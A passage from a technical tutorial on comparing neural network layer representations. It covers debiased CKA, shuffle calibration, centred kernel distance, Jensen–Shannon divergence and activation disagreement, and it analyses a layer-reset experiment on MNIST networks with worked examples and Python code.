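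They then compared layers of image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that each was paired with the wrong picture barely lowered the score. Without the shuffled comparison, a reader could easily have taken the original score as evidence that the classifiers and the brain process pictures similarly.

### The unbiased estimator and minibatches

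Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the remedy is to leave it out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero. Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the measure of dependence that CKA normalises:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2}{N-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

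The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and adds the products. The other two do the centring, so there is no need to subtract the column means beforehand. In Python:

```python
def hsic_u(K, L):
    n = len(K)
    K = K - np.diag(np.diag(K))
    L = L - np.diag(np.diag(L))
    k, l = K.sum(axis=0), L.sum(axis=0)
    total = (K * L).sum() + k.sum() * l.sum() / ((n-1) * (n-2))
    return (total - 2 * (k @ l) / (n-2)) / (n * (n-3))
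```

Using this estimate in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA gives what most papers call unbiased or debiased CKA. "Unbiased" is slightly inaccurate, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is itself biased, but the correction removes nearly all of the inflation. For the layer outputs $O$ and $A$ in the worked example, it lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.88. With the correction, unrelated layers score around zero, sometimes slightly below it.

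In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, the debiased score stayed at zero for random matrices of every width and for shuffled brain scans. It was small but positive for correctly matched scans of the early visual areas. Unlike the plain score, it also recovered a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas best match a network's lower layers and later areas best match its upper ones.

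Memory is a separate difficulty, since the estimator works on Gram matrices, which grow with the square of the number of inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, split the inputs into small batches and add up the HSIC estimates before dividing. If $K_b$ and $L_b$ are the Gram matrices for batch $b$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_b,K_b)}\,\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

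They used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times, drawing new batches on each pass. Whatever the batch size, the average converges to the value that the unbiased estimator would give for the whole data set. This requires using the unbiased estimator on each batch, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. With the plain estimator, two unrelated layers of 512 neurons would still score 0.67 after a thousand batches of 256.

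### Judging a score against chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction that works for any similarity measure, including those with no unbiased estimator. The experimenter shuffles the rows of one layer output, so that each input lines up with the wrong partner, and calculates the score again. Shuffling preserves everything about each layer except the match between them. After at least 200 shuffles, the experimenter finds the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescales the original score $s$:

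$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.67 becomes 0.24, close to the true value of 0.25 in the table above. The p-value is the share of scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The researchers tested the method on noise with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons. Calibrated scores stayed at zero, and false alarms occurred no more than 5% of the time. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the debiased estimator. The 200 shuffles added about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card, so computing time is no reason to omit them.

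Comparing many pairs of layers and reporting only the highest score also inflates the result, and shuffling can correct for this too. In simulations with networks of pure noise, the highest score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, and calibrating each pair separately did not solve the problem. The experimenter has to apply each shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again, and compare the original highest score with those from the shuffled data.

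The paper then re-examined a claim that vision and language models come to represent the world more alike as they become more capable. It compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching texts, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For unbiased CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, presumably because the unbiased estimator does not correct for the search for the best layers. The correlation hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, for a measure that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two layers share. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance after calibration, although the trend in CKA had largely disappeared.

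A reset layer can easily score above the chance level estimated by shuffling. A re-randomised layer receives the same images as the trained one, and random weights tend to keep similar images somewhat similar, so the two layers' outputs will almost always be related to some degree. The range of scores from many re-randomised copies of the same layer is a more informative baseline. Shuffling is still useful for checking how much of those scores comes from the sample size.

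### When the neurons are a sample too

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, which adds another source of error. Xiong and colleagues analyse both sources together for a relative of CKA, the centred kernel distance (CKD):

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L),$$

where $K$ and $L$ are Gram matrices divided by the number of neurons. The distance is zero when the two centred matrices are identical. It has no normalising denominator, so doubling every value in a layer changes it, but this also makes an unbiased estimator possible. As well as leaving out each input's comparison with itself, the estimator leaves out each neuron's comparison with itself in the first two terms.

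Their main result limits the variance of this estimator:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2\right)<C\left[\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right],\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1N+\frac1{D_X}+\frac1{D_Y}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on how extreme the neurons' values get. The inputs' dimension doesn't appear in $\varepsilon$, so the error shrinks just as fast for photographs as for much simpler inputs. The bound is tighter when the two systems are alike.

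Xiong and colleagues checked the predicted pattern on random networks whose inputs had 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions, on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and on recordings from three visual areas in two macaques. For the trained networks, the error shrank similarly on ImageNet test images and on a different set of pictures. They advise keeping the number of inputs about equal to the number of neurons, because increasing only one of them soon stops helping.

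That advice doesn't conflict with the figure of 19 inputs per neuron, because the two apply to different situations. The advice is for recorded neurons that are a sample from a larger population. If 512 neurons in each system were such a sample, going from 512 inputs to 10,000 would reduce $\varepsilon$ only from 0.0059 to 0.0040. In a reset test the experimenter records every neuron in the layer, so the only sampling error comes from the inputs, and adding more inputs keeps reducing it.

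The bound gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not its actual size, because the researchers did not try to find a sharp constant. To estimate the error in practice, they recommend repeatedly resampling both inputs and neurons, except when the distance is close to zero, where resampling is unreliable. They do not argue that CKD is a better measure than CKA.

### Which inputs, and where to record

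For a reset test, the obvious inputs are the test images used to measure accuracy, because the score and the accuracy then describe behaviour on the same images. Training images are an option if the test set is too small for the width of the layer. The score might reflect only how well a layer separates the classes. Kornblith and colleagues checked this by calculating CKA within each CIFAR10 class and averaging, and the results were similar to those for all images together. A few unusual inputs can also dominate the score, so it helps to repeat the calculation on different subsets.

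The next choice is whether to record values before or after the non-linear function. Take a neuron with values $(-1,-3,2,4)$ on four inputs, and an altered version with values $(-3,-1,2,4)$. Before ReLU, linear CKA between them is 0.74. After ReLU, both are $(0,0,2,4)$ and the score is 1. The later layers receive only the values after ReLU, so the difference cannot affect the network's outputs. Recording after the non-linear function is therefore the better default for relating similarity to accuracy, though recording before it makes sense for studying the weights themselves.

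In a residual block, the values after the skip connection include the block's input, which a reset leaves unchanged. A score taken there can stay high even if the new weights compute something quite different. A score taken just before the input is added back shows how much the block's own contribution has changed. Kornblith and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found that values recorded after skip connections resemble each other more than they resemble values from inside the blocks.

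The recording point also explains why linear CKA's results varied widely in the layer-matching check on Transformers. It did best on values taken after a scaling step and worst on values taken after the residual addition. CCA, which is unaffected by the scaling of individual neurons, gave identical results immediately before and after the scaling step.

Convolutional layers produce a grid of positions for each image, with several channels at each position. There are three common ways to turn this into a matrix:

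- Treat every channel at every position as a neuron. This keeps all the detail but makes the matrix very wide. A layer with 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 16,384 columns, and its chance score on 10,000 images could be as high as 0.62 with the plain estimator.
- Average each channel over the grid. The same layer then has 16 columns and a chance score below 0.01, but the matrix no longer shows where in the image anything was.
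- Treat every position as a separate input. This gives many rows and few columns, but neighbouring positions are far from independent, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks.

For text, each row can represent a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole text. Kornblith and colleagues gave each of 75,804 tokens its own row, although the tokens came from only 3,000 sentences. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* averages the tokens of each text into one row. With one row per token, a shuffled baseline should keep tokens from the same sentence together, because the p-value is valid only if the shuffled units are interchangeable.

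### Linear or RBF kernel

The linear kernel has no width to choose and allows the smaller cross-product calculation. The width of an RBF (Gaussian) kernel can change the result considerably. When Kornblith and colleagues matched the layers of convolutional networks, their narrowest RBF kernel did much worse than the linear one, but their widest, at 0.8 times the median distance between inputs, did equally well. The RBF kernel does better in some places, such as after the residual addition in Transformers, where linear CKA did worst and an RBF kernel with a width of 0.4 matched 98.1% of the sublayers.

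A much narrower kernel measures something different. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) compared the layers of ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, with its output layer on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers onwards. With an RBF kernel only 0.2 times as wide as the average distance to the nearest neighbour, similarity stayed low for most of the network and then rose sharply near the end, and this rise was sharper for narrower kernels.

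The researchers propose that linear CKA picks up broad groupings, such as animals and artefacts, which form in the middle layers and help the final classification. The narrow kernel depends on which images are close neighbours, and those neighbours change abruptly in the last few layers. A reset that scrambled fine distinctions but left the broad groups in place could therefore affect the narrow kernel much more than the linear one.

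The unbiased estimator is essential for narrow kernels because, as the width shrinks, each input becomes similar only to itself. Every Gram matrix then approaches the identity, and the plain score approaches 1 for any two layers. A sensible routine is to report linear CKA and repeat the calculation with an RBF kernel at two or three widths. If the results disagree, the layers probably differ at one scale and agree at another.

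### What to report

Readers can interpret a CKA value only if they know how the experimenter obtained it. A report should state:

- the inputs: how many, from which data set, and how many neurons the layer has;
- the estimator: plain or unbiased, the batch size if there were batches, and the kernel with its width;
- the layer point: before or after the non-linear function and any skip connection, and how grids or tokens became rows and columns;
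- the chance level: the scores after shuffling and, for a reset layer, the scores of several re-randomised copies;
- the spread over seeds: how much the score varies between separately trained networks, and between fresh draws of weights for the same layer.

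## Jensen–Shannon divergence and activation disagreement

Mason-Williams and colleagues scored reset layers with two other data-based measures, Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and activation disagreement. Unlike linear CKA, both compare each neuron only with the neuron in the same position in the other version of the layer.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS divergence compares probability distributions, but the values in a layer output can be negative and need not add up to 1. The first step is therefore to turn each row into probabilities. The usual tool is the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each value and divides by the row's total. For input $i$ and neuron $j$,

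$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{X_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{D}e^{X_{ik}}}.$$

The same calculation on the other layer output, $Y$, gives $q_{ij}$. The second step is to average the two distributions, $m_{ij}=(p_{ij}+q_{ij})/2$, and the third is to measure how far each one lies from that average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{m_{ij}}.$$

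It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The JS divergence for one input is the mean of the two KL divergences, and the score for the layer is the mean over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{JS}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m_i)+\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,m_i)\Big].$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ generally differs from the divergence from $q$ to $p$, and it is infinite if $q$ is zero somewhere that $p$ is not. Comparing each distribution with their average, $m$, avoids both problems. Since $m$ is never less than half of $p$ or half of $q$, neither KL divergence in the formula can exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

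Jensen–Shannon divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, which give it a maximum of 1. Some papers report its square root, the JS distance, so published values are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base and are all divergences or all distances.

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between $p$ and $q$, then draw one neuron from the chosen distribution. The JS divergence is the average information, in bits, that the neuron gives about the result of the coin flip. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one bit if they do not overlap.

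Mason-Williams and colleagues define the measure without specifying whether the softmax runs across neurons or inputs. The formula above runs it across neurons, as is standard for class predictions.

### Activation disagreement

A ReLU neuron is active on an input if its value is positive and inactive otherwise. Activation disagreement is the share of neuron-and-input pairs for which the two versions of the layer differ in this respect:

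$$\mathrm{AD}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\big[(X_{ij}>0)\neq(Y_{ij}>0)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. It doesn't matter whether the experimenter records before or after ReLU, which never changes whether a value is positive. Other functions can be less convenient. GELU, common in language models, gives small negative values where ReLU would give zero, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as active.

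Both measures are short in Python:

```python
from scipy.special import softmax, rel_entr

def js(X, Y):
    P, Q = softmax(X, axis=1), softmax(Y, axis=1)
    M = (P + Q) / 2
    return (rel_entr(P, M) + rel_entr(Q, M)).sum(axis=1).mean() / 2

def disagreement(X, Y):
    return ((X > 0) != (Y > 0)).mean()
```

Activation disagreement depends on how often neurons are active. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half the inputs disagree 50% of the time. If each is active on 10% of inputs, they disagree 18% of the time, since $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$. If a reset silenced a layer whose neurons were each active on 10% of inputs, the disagreement would be 10%, so the silenced layer would look closer to the original than an unrelated layer with 18% disagreement.

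Klabunde and colleagues describe a correction for a similar problem with class predictions, Cohen's kappa. Applied to neurons, it is

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated neurons. In the sparse layer example, the silenced version also gets a kappa of 0, because the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance are both 10%. Mason-Williams and colleagues report the percentage without correcting for chance.

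### The worked example again

The worked example for linear CKA, with the trained layer's output $O$ and its altered copies $A$, $B$ and $C$, shows how the measures differ. A readout that takes the sign of neuron 1 represents the rest of the network. It stays fixed when the layer changes, as the later layers do in a reset test. For $O$, the readout gives plus, plus, minus, minus.

For input 3, the JS calculation starts from the rows $(-2,1)$ in $O$ and $(-2,-1)$ in $A$. Softmax turns these into $(0.047,0.953)$ and $(0.269,0.731)$, whose average is $(0.158,0.842)$. The KL divergences to the average are 0.061 and 0.040, and their mean is 0.050. Input 4 gives the same value by symmetry, and inputs 1 and 2 give zero because their rows have not changed. The mean over the four inputs is 0.025.

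Two of the eight values in $A$ differ in sign from those in $O$, both in neuron 2, so the activation disagreement is 25%. In $B$, both neurons differ in sign from $O$ on inputs 2 and 3, so the disagreement is 50%. This is the level expected by chance, since every neuron here is active on half the inputs.

| Copy | Linear CKA | JS divergence (nats) | Activation disagreement | Readout errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
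| $A$: exchange two entries of neuron 2 | 0.94 | 0.025 | 25% | 0 of 4 |
| $B$: exchange the neurons | 1 | 0.31 | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| $C$: double every value | 1 | 0.015 | 0% | 0 of 4 |

Linear CKA gives $B$ a perfect score and $A$ a slightly lower one. The other two measures put $A$ much closer to the original than $B$, which is consistent with the readout failing on half the inputs for $B$ and none for $A$.

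The agreement depends partly on the readout. If the readout took the sign of neuron 2 instead, it would make two errors on each of $A$ and $B$. None of the three measures accounts for how the next layer uses each neuron, so none could tell these two cases apart.

JS divergence also depends on whether the experimenter records activations before or after ReLU. The table uses the values before ReLU. After ReLU, JS divergence is 0.014 for $A$, 0.14 for $B$ and 0.015 for $C$. $B$ is still clearly the worst, but a harmless doubling now scores about the same as scrambling one of the two neurons on half the inputs.

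### Hidden neurons are not classes

JS divergence is more commonly used to compare two networks' final predictions. A classifier's last layer has one neuron per class, and the softmax of its values is the network's estimate of each class's probability. The divergence therefore measures how differently the two networks distribute their confidence over the classes. Klabunde and colleagues list it among functional measures and give the same formula as above, with class probabilities in place of $p$ and $q$.

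Final predictions and hidden layers need different treatment because only the output columns have a fixed meaning across networks. Column 3 of the final output, for example, represents the same class in every network trained on the same task. A measure that ignores column order would be useless for comparing predictions, because it would rate two networks as equivalent even if they were certain of different classes.

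Mason-Williams and colleagues apply the JS distance to the final predictions to check that resets which preserve accuracy also preserve the network's individual answers. They also apply the JS divergence to the hidden layer's output to test whether it separates the two kinds of reset. The distance measures the effect of a reset after it has passed through all the later layers, so a close relation to accuracy is hardly surprising, while the divergence measures the effect only at the layer itself. The two coincide for the last layer, whose output is the set of class scores.

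Applying softmax to a hidden layer treats its neurons as competing classes, even though any number of them can be strongly active at once. This affects the score in several ways.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the values in a row. Adding the same number to every neuron on one input therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, although the next layer would receive quite different values. In a fourth copy, $-O$, every value has the opposite sign. Its readout is wrong on all four inputs and its activation disagreement is 100%, but its JS divergence is 0.31, the same as for $B$. For input 1, the row is $(-2,-1)$ in $-O$, and adding 3 to both values gives $(1,2)$, the row in $B$. Each of the other rows also differs by a constant, so softmax gives both copies the same probabilities.

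Because softmax is exponential, the largest activations can dominate the distribution. In a layer of 512 neurons, one neuron with a value of 10 gets 98% of the probability if all the others are at zero, so the score depends almost entirely on whether that neuron keeps its value. With a value of 2 it gets only 1.4%, and the distribution is so flat that large relative changes in the neurons barely affect the score. An inactive neuron still contributes $e^0=1$ to the softmax total, while one that has just become active at 0.1 contributes 1.105, so a neuron switching on or off affects JS divergence much less than activation disagreement.

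For small changes, the score reduces to a simpler quantity. If $d_{ij}=X_{ij}-Y_{ij}$ is the change in each neuron, then for input $i$

$$\mathrm{JS}_i\approx\frac18\left[\sum_j m_{ij}d_{ij}^2-\Big(\sum_j m_{ij}d_{ij}\Big)^2\right].$$

The bracket is the variance of the changes across neurons, with more weight on neurons that have high values. On input 1 of copy $C$, the approximation gives 0.020 and the exact value is 0.018. So JS divergence on a hidden layer is roughly a weighted squared distance between matching neurons. This distance is reasonable to measure, and it separated the two kinds of reset in the reset test, but the probabilities used to compute it are not the network's predictions of anything.

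### What the measures ignore, and where they apply

The table shows how changing only one of the two layer outputs affects each score. The linear CKA entries follow from the invariances already derived.

| Change to one layer output | Linear CKA | JS divergence | Activation disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | same | changes | changes |
| Rotate the layer output | same | changes | changes |
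| Multiply all values by one positive number | same | changes | same |
| Multiply each neuron by its own positive number | changes | changes | same |
| Add a constant to one neuron on every input | same | changes | can change |
| Add a constant to every neuron on one input | changes | same | can change |
| Use layers of different widths | possible | not possible | not possible |

Activation disagreement is unaffected by more kinds of rescaling than linear CKA is. Doubling only the second neuron of $O$ lowers linear CKA to 0.86 but leaves disagreement at zero. Disagreement therefore does not detect some changes in activation strength that could greatly affect the next layer.

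The first row of the table matters most in practice. If two networks start from different random weights, neuron 7 in one has no particular relation to neuron 7 in the other. JS divergence and activation disagreement would be large even if the two layers contained the same neurons in a different order. Unlike linear CKA, they cannot directly compare separately trained networks.

In a reset test, neurons in the same position correspond, because the reset neuron 7 sends its output through the same connections as the trained neuron 7 did. Neuron-by-neuron measures can therefore be used here and, for the same reason, when comparing a network with an altered version of itself, such as one with some weights removed or stored at lower precision.

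Experimenters could first pair up the neurons of two separate networks and then apply a neuron-by-neuron measure. Klabunde and colleagues describe several ways to pair them. The simplest matches each neuron with the one in the other layer that it correlates with most strongly. Another, the soft matching distance, splits each neuron's weight among several partners and so can handle layers of different widths. Pairing is unsuitable for a reset test, though, because it would match the neurons of copy $B$ with their originals, and the measure would show no difference even though the readout makes two errors in four.

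### A divergence that needs no matched neurons

The neurons must be matched because softmax is applied across them, not because of JS divergence itself. Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, instead builds the distributions from what a linear readout of each layer would predict before the readout is trained.

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. If $\beta$ is the list of weights, the readout's predictions for the $N$ inputs are $X\beta$. If the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the predictions are also normally distributed, with covariance $\sigma^2XX^\top$. Two inputs whose activations have a large dot product therefore tend to receive similar predictions.

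Schütt scales the covariance to an average variance of 1 per input and mixes in some noise, so that the predictions follow

$$\mathbf y\sim\mathcal N\left(0,\;(1-a)\,\frac{N\,XX^\top}{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top)}+aI\right),$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of noise. The dissimilarity of two layers is the JS distance between their two distributions, using logarithms to base 2. It indicates how easily someone could tell which layer a random readout came from. There is no closed formula for the JS divergence between two normal distributions, so Schütt estimates it from 10,000 random draws from each.

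The formula depends on the layer output only through its Gram matrix, $XX^\top$. Reordering or rotating the neurons therefore has no effect, the scaling step removes any overall factor, and the layers can have different widths. Copies $B$ and $C$ would both be at distance zero from $O$, and $A$ would not. Linear CKA gives the same ordering. Schütt does not centre the layer output, so adding a constant to a neuron's output changes his distance but not linear CKA.

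The noise prevents the distances from saturating. Any two layers become easier to tell apart with more images, so without enough noise nearly all distances end up close to 1. Schütt increases the share of noise with the number of images, $a=bN/(1+bN)$, and chooses $b=1/100$ after trying a few examples. Noise then makes up half the variance for 100 images and two-thirds for 200. The measure's sensitivity depends on $b$, so distances calculated with different values of $b$ are not comparable.

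Schütt compared JS distance with other measures on 25 layers from two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using 100 random samples of 100 photographs. The results broadly agreed with linear CKA, but JS distances between layers were generally larger and varied less between samples. Their median standard deviation was 0.008, against 0.016 for linear CKA, although with only 25 photographs the two measures were about equally variable. Calculation time grows with the cube of the number of inputs, which limits the method to a few thousand. An experimenter would therefore have to use a subset of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Schütt recommends a related measure, total variation distance, over JS distance because it gave almost identical results and is easier to estimate.

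*Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) also avoids matching neurons, using a quantum version of JS divergence that works directly on similarity matrices. The general form of this divergence takes two matrices, each scaled so its diagonal sums to 1, and compares the entropy of their average with the average of their entropies. A matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ has entropy $-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$.

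The Gram matrices of $O$ and $A$ each have eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of variance along their two principal directions, and an entropy of 0.500 nats. They share the first direction but not the second, so their average has eigenvalues 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.639 nats. The divergence is therefore 0.139 nats, or exactly 0.2 bits. The value in bits equals the share of variance in the direction that $A$ has lost, whereas linear CKA fell by only 0.06. $B$ and $C$ again score zero.

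Gram matrices and readouts are also connected more generally. Xiong and colleagues, crediting Harvey and colleagues, note that their centred kernel distance, which is related to CKA but unnormalised, equals the average difference between the signals that linear readouts would decode from the two layers. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) uses readouts more directly, fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer and comparing their predictions on held-out inputs.

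These readouts are all new, either random or fitted to the layer in question. A classifier fitted to copy $B$ would learn to use neuron 2 and would reproduce the original answers on all four inputs. The fixed readout and the trained layers that follow a reset layer are not refitted, so they cannot adapt in this way.

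## Running the reset test, and what it found

In 2026, Mason-Williams and colleagues published a test of how well linear CKA, JS divergence, activation disagreement and a set of data-free measures track the accuracy a network keeps after a reset. They had run the data-free part a year earlier. *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025) reports those results layer by layer, which makes the averages in the later paper easier to interpret.

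### The procedure

The network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, passes them through five hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons and ends in a layer with ten outputs, one per digit. The researchers label its six sets of weights FC1 to FC6. They trained 100 such networks, each from different random initial weights, and saved a copy of those weights. The trained networks averaged 96.8% accuracy on the test images.

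For each network and each layer, the test then goes as follows:

1. Run the test images through the trained network and record the layer's output.
2. Reset the layer's weights and biases in one of the two ways.
3. Run the same images again, and record the layer's new output and the network's accuracy.
4. Calculate the measure between the two outputs.

With 100 networks, six layers and two kinds of reset, this gives 1,200 damaged networks. The last step is to correlate the measure with accuracy, separately for each layer. In Python, with `cka` standing for the three-line calculation given earlier:

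```python
rows = []
for net, start in zip(trained, starts):
    for l in range(6):
        original = layer_output(net, l, images)
        fresh = new_network()
        for kind, source in [("re-init", start), ("re-random", fresh)]:
            reset = copy.deepcopy(net)
            reset.layers[l].load_state_dict(source.layers[l].state_dict())
            score = cka(original, layer_output(reset, l, images))
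            rows.append((l, kind, score, accuracy(reset, images, labels)))

for l in range(6):
    score, acc = zip(*[(r[2], r[3]) for r in rows if r[0] == l])
    print(l + 1, spearmanr(score, acc).statistic, kendalltau(score, acc).statistic)
```

Training took about a minute per network on a graphics card and each evaluation took about six seconds, so the small-scale experiment needed less than four hours of computing.

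The researchers summarise the relation between a measure and accuracy mainly with three statistics. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation calculated on the ranks of the values. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of damaged networks that the measure and accuracy put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The regression error is the typical distance, in percentage points, between the actual accuracies and the best straight line through the results. A good similarity score should correlate positively with accuracy, and a good divergence or disagreement negatively, so only the sizes of the correlations are comparable across measures.

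### What each reset did to accuracy

The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points. The spread is the standard deviation across the 100 networks, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Layer | Re-initialised | Spread | Re-randomised | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1 | −39.9 | 9.4 | −86.9 | 2.2 |
| FC2 | −6.3 | 3.3 | −86.7 | 2.7 |
| FC3 | −1.9 | 1.3 | −86.6 | 3.3 |
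| FC4 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −87.4 | 4.2 |
| FC5 | −1.7 | 1.1 | −87.0 | 4.8 |
| FC6 | −7.0 | 3.3 | −86.8 | 6.8 |

Re-randomising any layer leaves the network's accuracy at about 10%, which is chance. Re-initialising FC1 leaves it at 57%, and re-initialising any other layer leaves it between 90% and 95%. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore treat FC1 as critical under re-initialisation and the other five layers as robust to it.

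A layer can be robust on average but critical in some networks. If a layer counts as robust when the network stays within 10% of its original accuracy after the layer is re-initialised, the cut-off is about 87%. Networks with a re-initialised FC6 average 89.9% accuracy with a spread of 3.3 points, so FC6 is robust in most networks but not all.

The damage can also be measured by the rise in loss, the error score that training minimises. Re-initialising FC2 lowers accuracy by 6.3 points and raises the loss by 0.29, while re-initialising FC5 lowers accuracy by only 1.7 points but raises the loss by 0.36. Loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the right digit, so a network with a re-initialised FC5 usually still picks the right digit but gives it less probability. The correlations below are all with accuracy, and a measure could predict one kind of damage well and the other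 badly.

The spread after re-randomisation grows with depth, from 2.2 points at FC1 to 6.8 at FC6, presumably because the layers below FC6 still sort the images by digit. A random final layer then tends to send most images of one digit to the same label, which is occasionally the right one by luck. No measure of the layer's similarity to its trained version should be expected to predict this.

The table is useful for judging a measure because the two resets of the same layer give very different accuracies. They differ by 47 points at FC1 and by 80 to 86 points at the other layers, which is many times the spread among results for either reset, and almost no results for any layer fall in between.

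### The baseline from weights alone

The main data-free measure in the test is the power-law exponent $\alpha$. Its proponents regard values between 2 and 6 as the sign of a well-trained layer. In the trained MNIST networks, the average for each of the six layers was between 3.8 and 4.8. But when the researchers drew 10,000 untrained layers of 512 by 512 weights, 16.6% of them also fell between 2 and 6.

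Resetting a layer scattered $\alpha$ widely, mostly to values above 6, whether or not the network stayed accurate. In the workshop paper, Mason-Williams and colleagues give $\alpha$'s Spearman correlation with accuracy for each layer. The six values range from −0.211 at FC5 to 0.133 at FC6, and their mean is −0.053, as both papers report. The mean Kendall correlation is −0.035. None of the 48 correlations for the workshop paper's eight data-free measures exceeds 0.211 in absolute value. With 200 damaged networks per layer, about 95% of correlations would fall within 0.14 of zero by chance alone. A few of the 48 fall outside that range but are still far too small to be useful.

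The regression errors say more than they seem to at first. For $\alpha$ they are 24.4 points at FC1 and between 39.9 and 42.6 points at the other layers. Suppose someone ignored $\alpha$ and guessed the average accuracy every time. At FC1, half the networks are at about 57.0% and half at about 9.9%, so the guess would be wrong by around 23.5 points in each case. Adding the spread within the two groups brings the error to

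$$\sqrt{23.5^2+\tfrac12\left(9.4^2+2.2^2\right)}\approx 24.5.$$

Using $\alpha$ improves on this by less than a tenth of a point. The same calculation gives between 40.3 and 43.1 for the other layers, again barely above the reported errors.

The errors fit only if each layer's correlation pools the two kinds of reset in equal numbers, which is how the charts in the workshop paper plot them. Each correlation therefore mixes the difference between the two kinds of reset with any differences within each kind.

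### How much of a correlation is separation

Activation disagreement tracked accuracy far better than $\alpha$ did. Its correlations with accuracy averaged −0.776 (Spearman) and −0.5375 (Kendall) across layers. Re-initialised layers mostly switched on and off for the same inputs as the trained ones, while re-randomised layers often did not.

Mason-Williams and colleagues give no benchmark for these two numbers, but one is easy to derive. Suppose there are two groups of $n$ networks, one re-initialised and one re-randomised, and every network in the first has higher accuracy and lower disagreement than every network in the second. Suppose also that the measure is unrelated to accuracy within each group, so it can distinguish only which kind of reset a layer has had.

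The re-randomised networks take accuracy ranks 1 to $n$ and the re-initialised ones take ranks $n+1$ to $2n$. The average ranks of the two groups are $n$ apart, so the variance between the groups is $n^2/4$. The variance of all $2n$ ranks is $(4n^2-1)/12$. Since only the difference between groups contributes to the correlation, its size is

$$|\rho|=\frac{n^2/4}{(4n^2-1)/12}=\frac{3n^2}{4n^2-1}\approx 0.75.$$

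For Kendall's tau, the $n^2$ pairs with one network from each group all support the relation, and the pairs inside a group cancel out on average. There are $n(2n-1)$ pairs altogether, so

$$|\tau|=\frac{n^2}{n(2n-1)}=\frac{n}{2n-1}\approx 0.50.$$

| What the measure can do | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Separate the two resets, with no relation inside either group | 0.75 | 0.50 |
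| Also rank the re-initialised networks perfectly | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Rank every network perfectly | 1 | 1 |
| Activation disagreement (sign dropped) | 0.776 | 0.5375 |

The correlation of 0.776 between disagreement and accuracy is only slightly above 0.75, so it is mostly evidence that disagreement separates the two resets, rather than that it predicts accuracy well.

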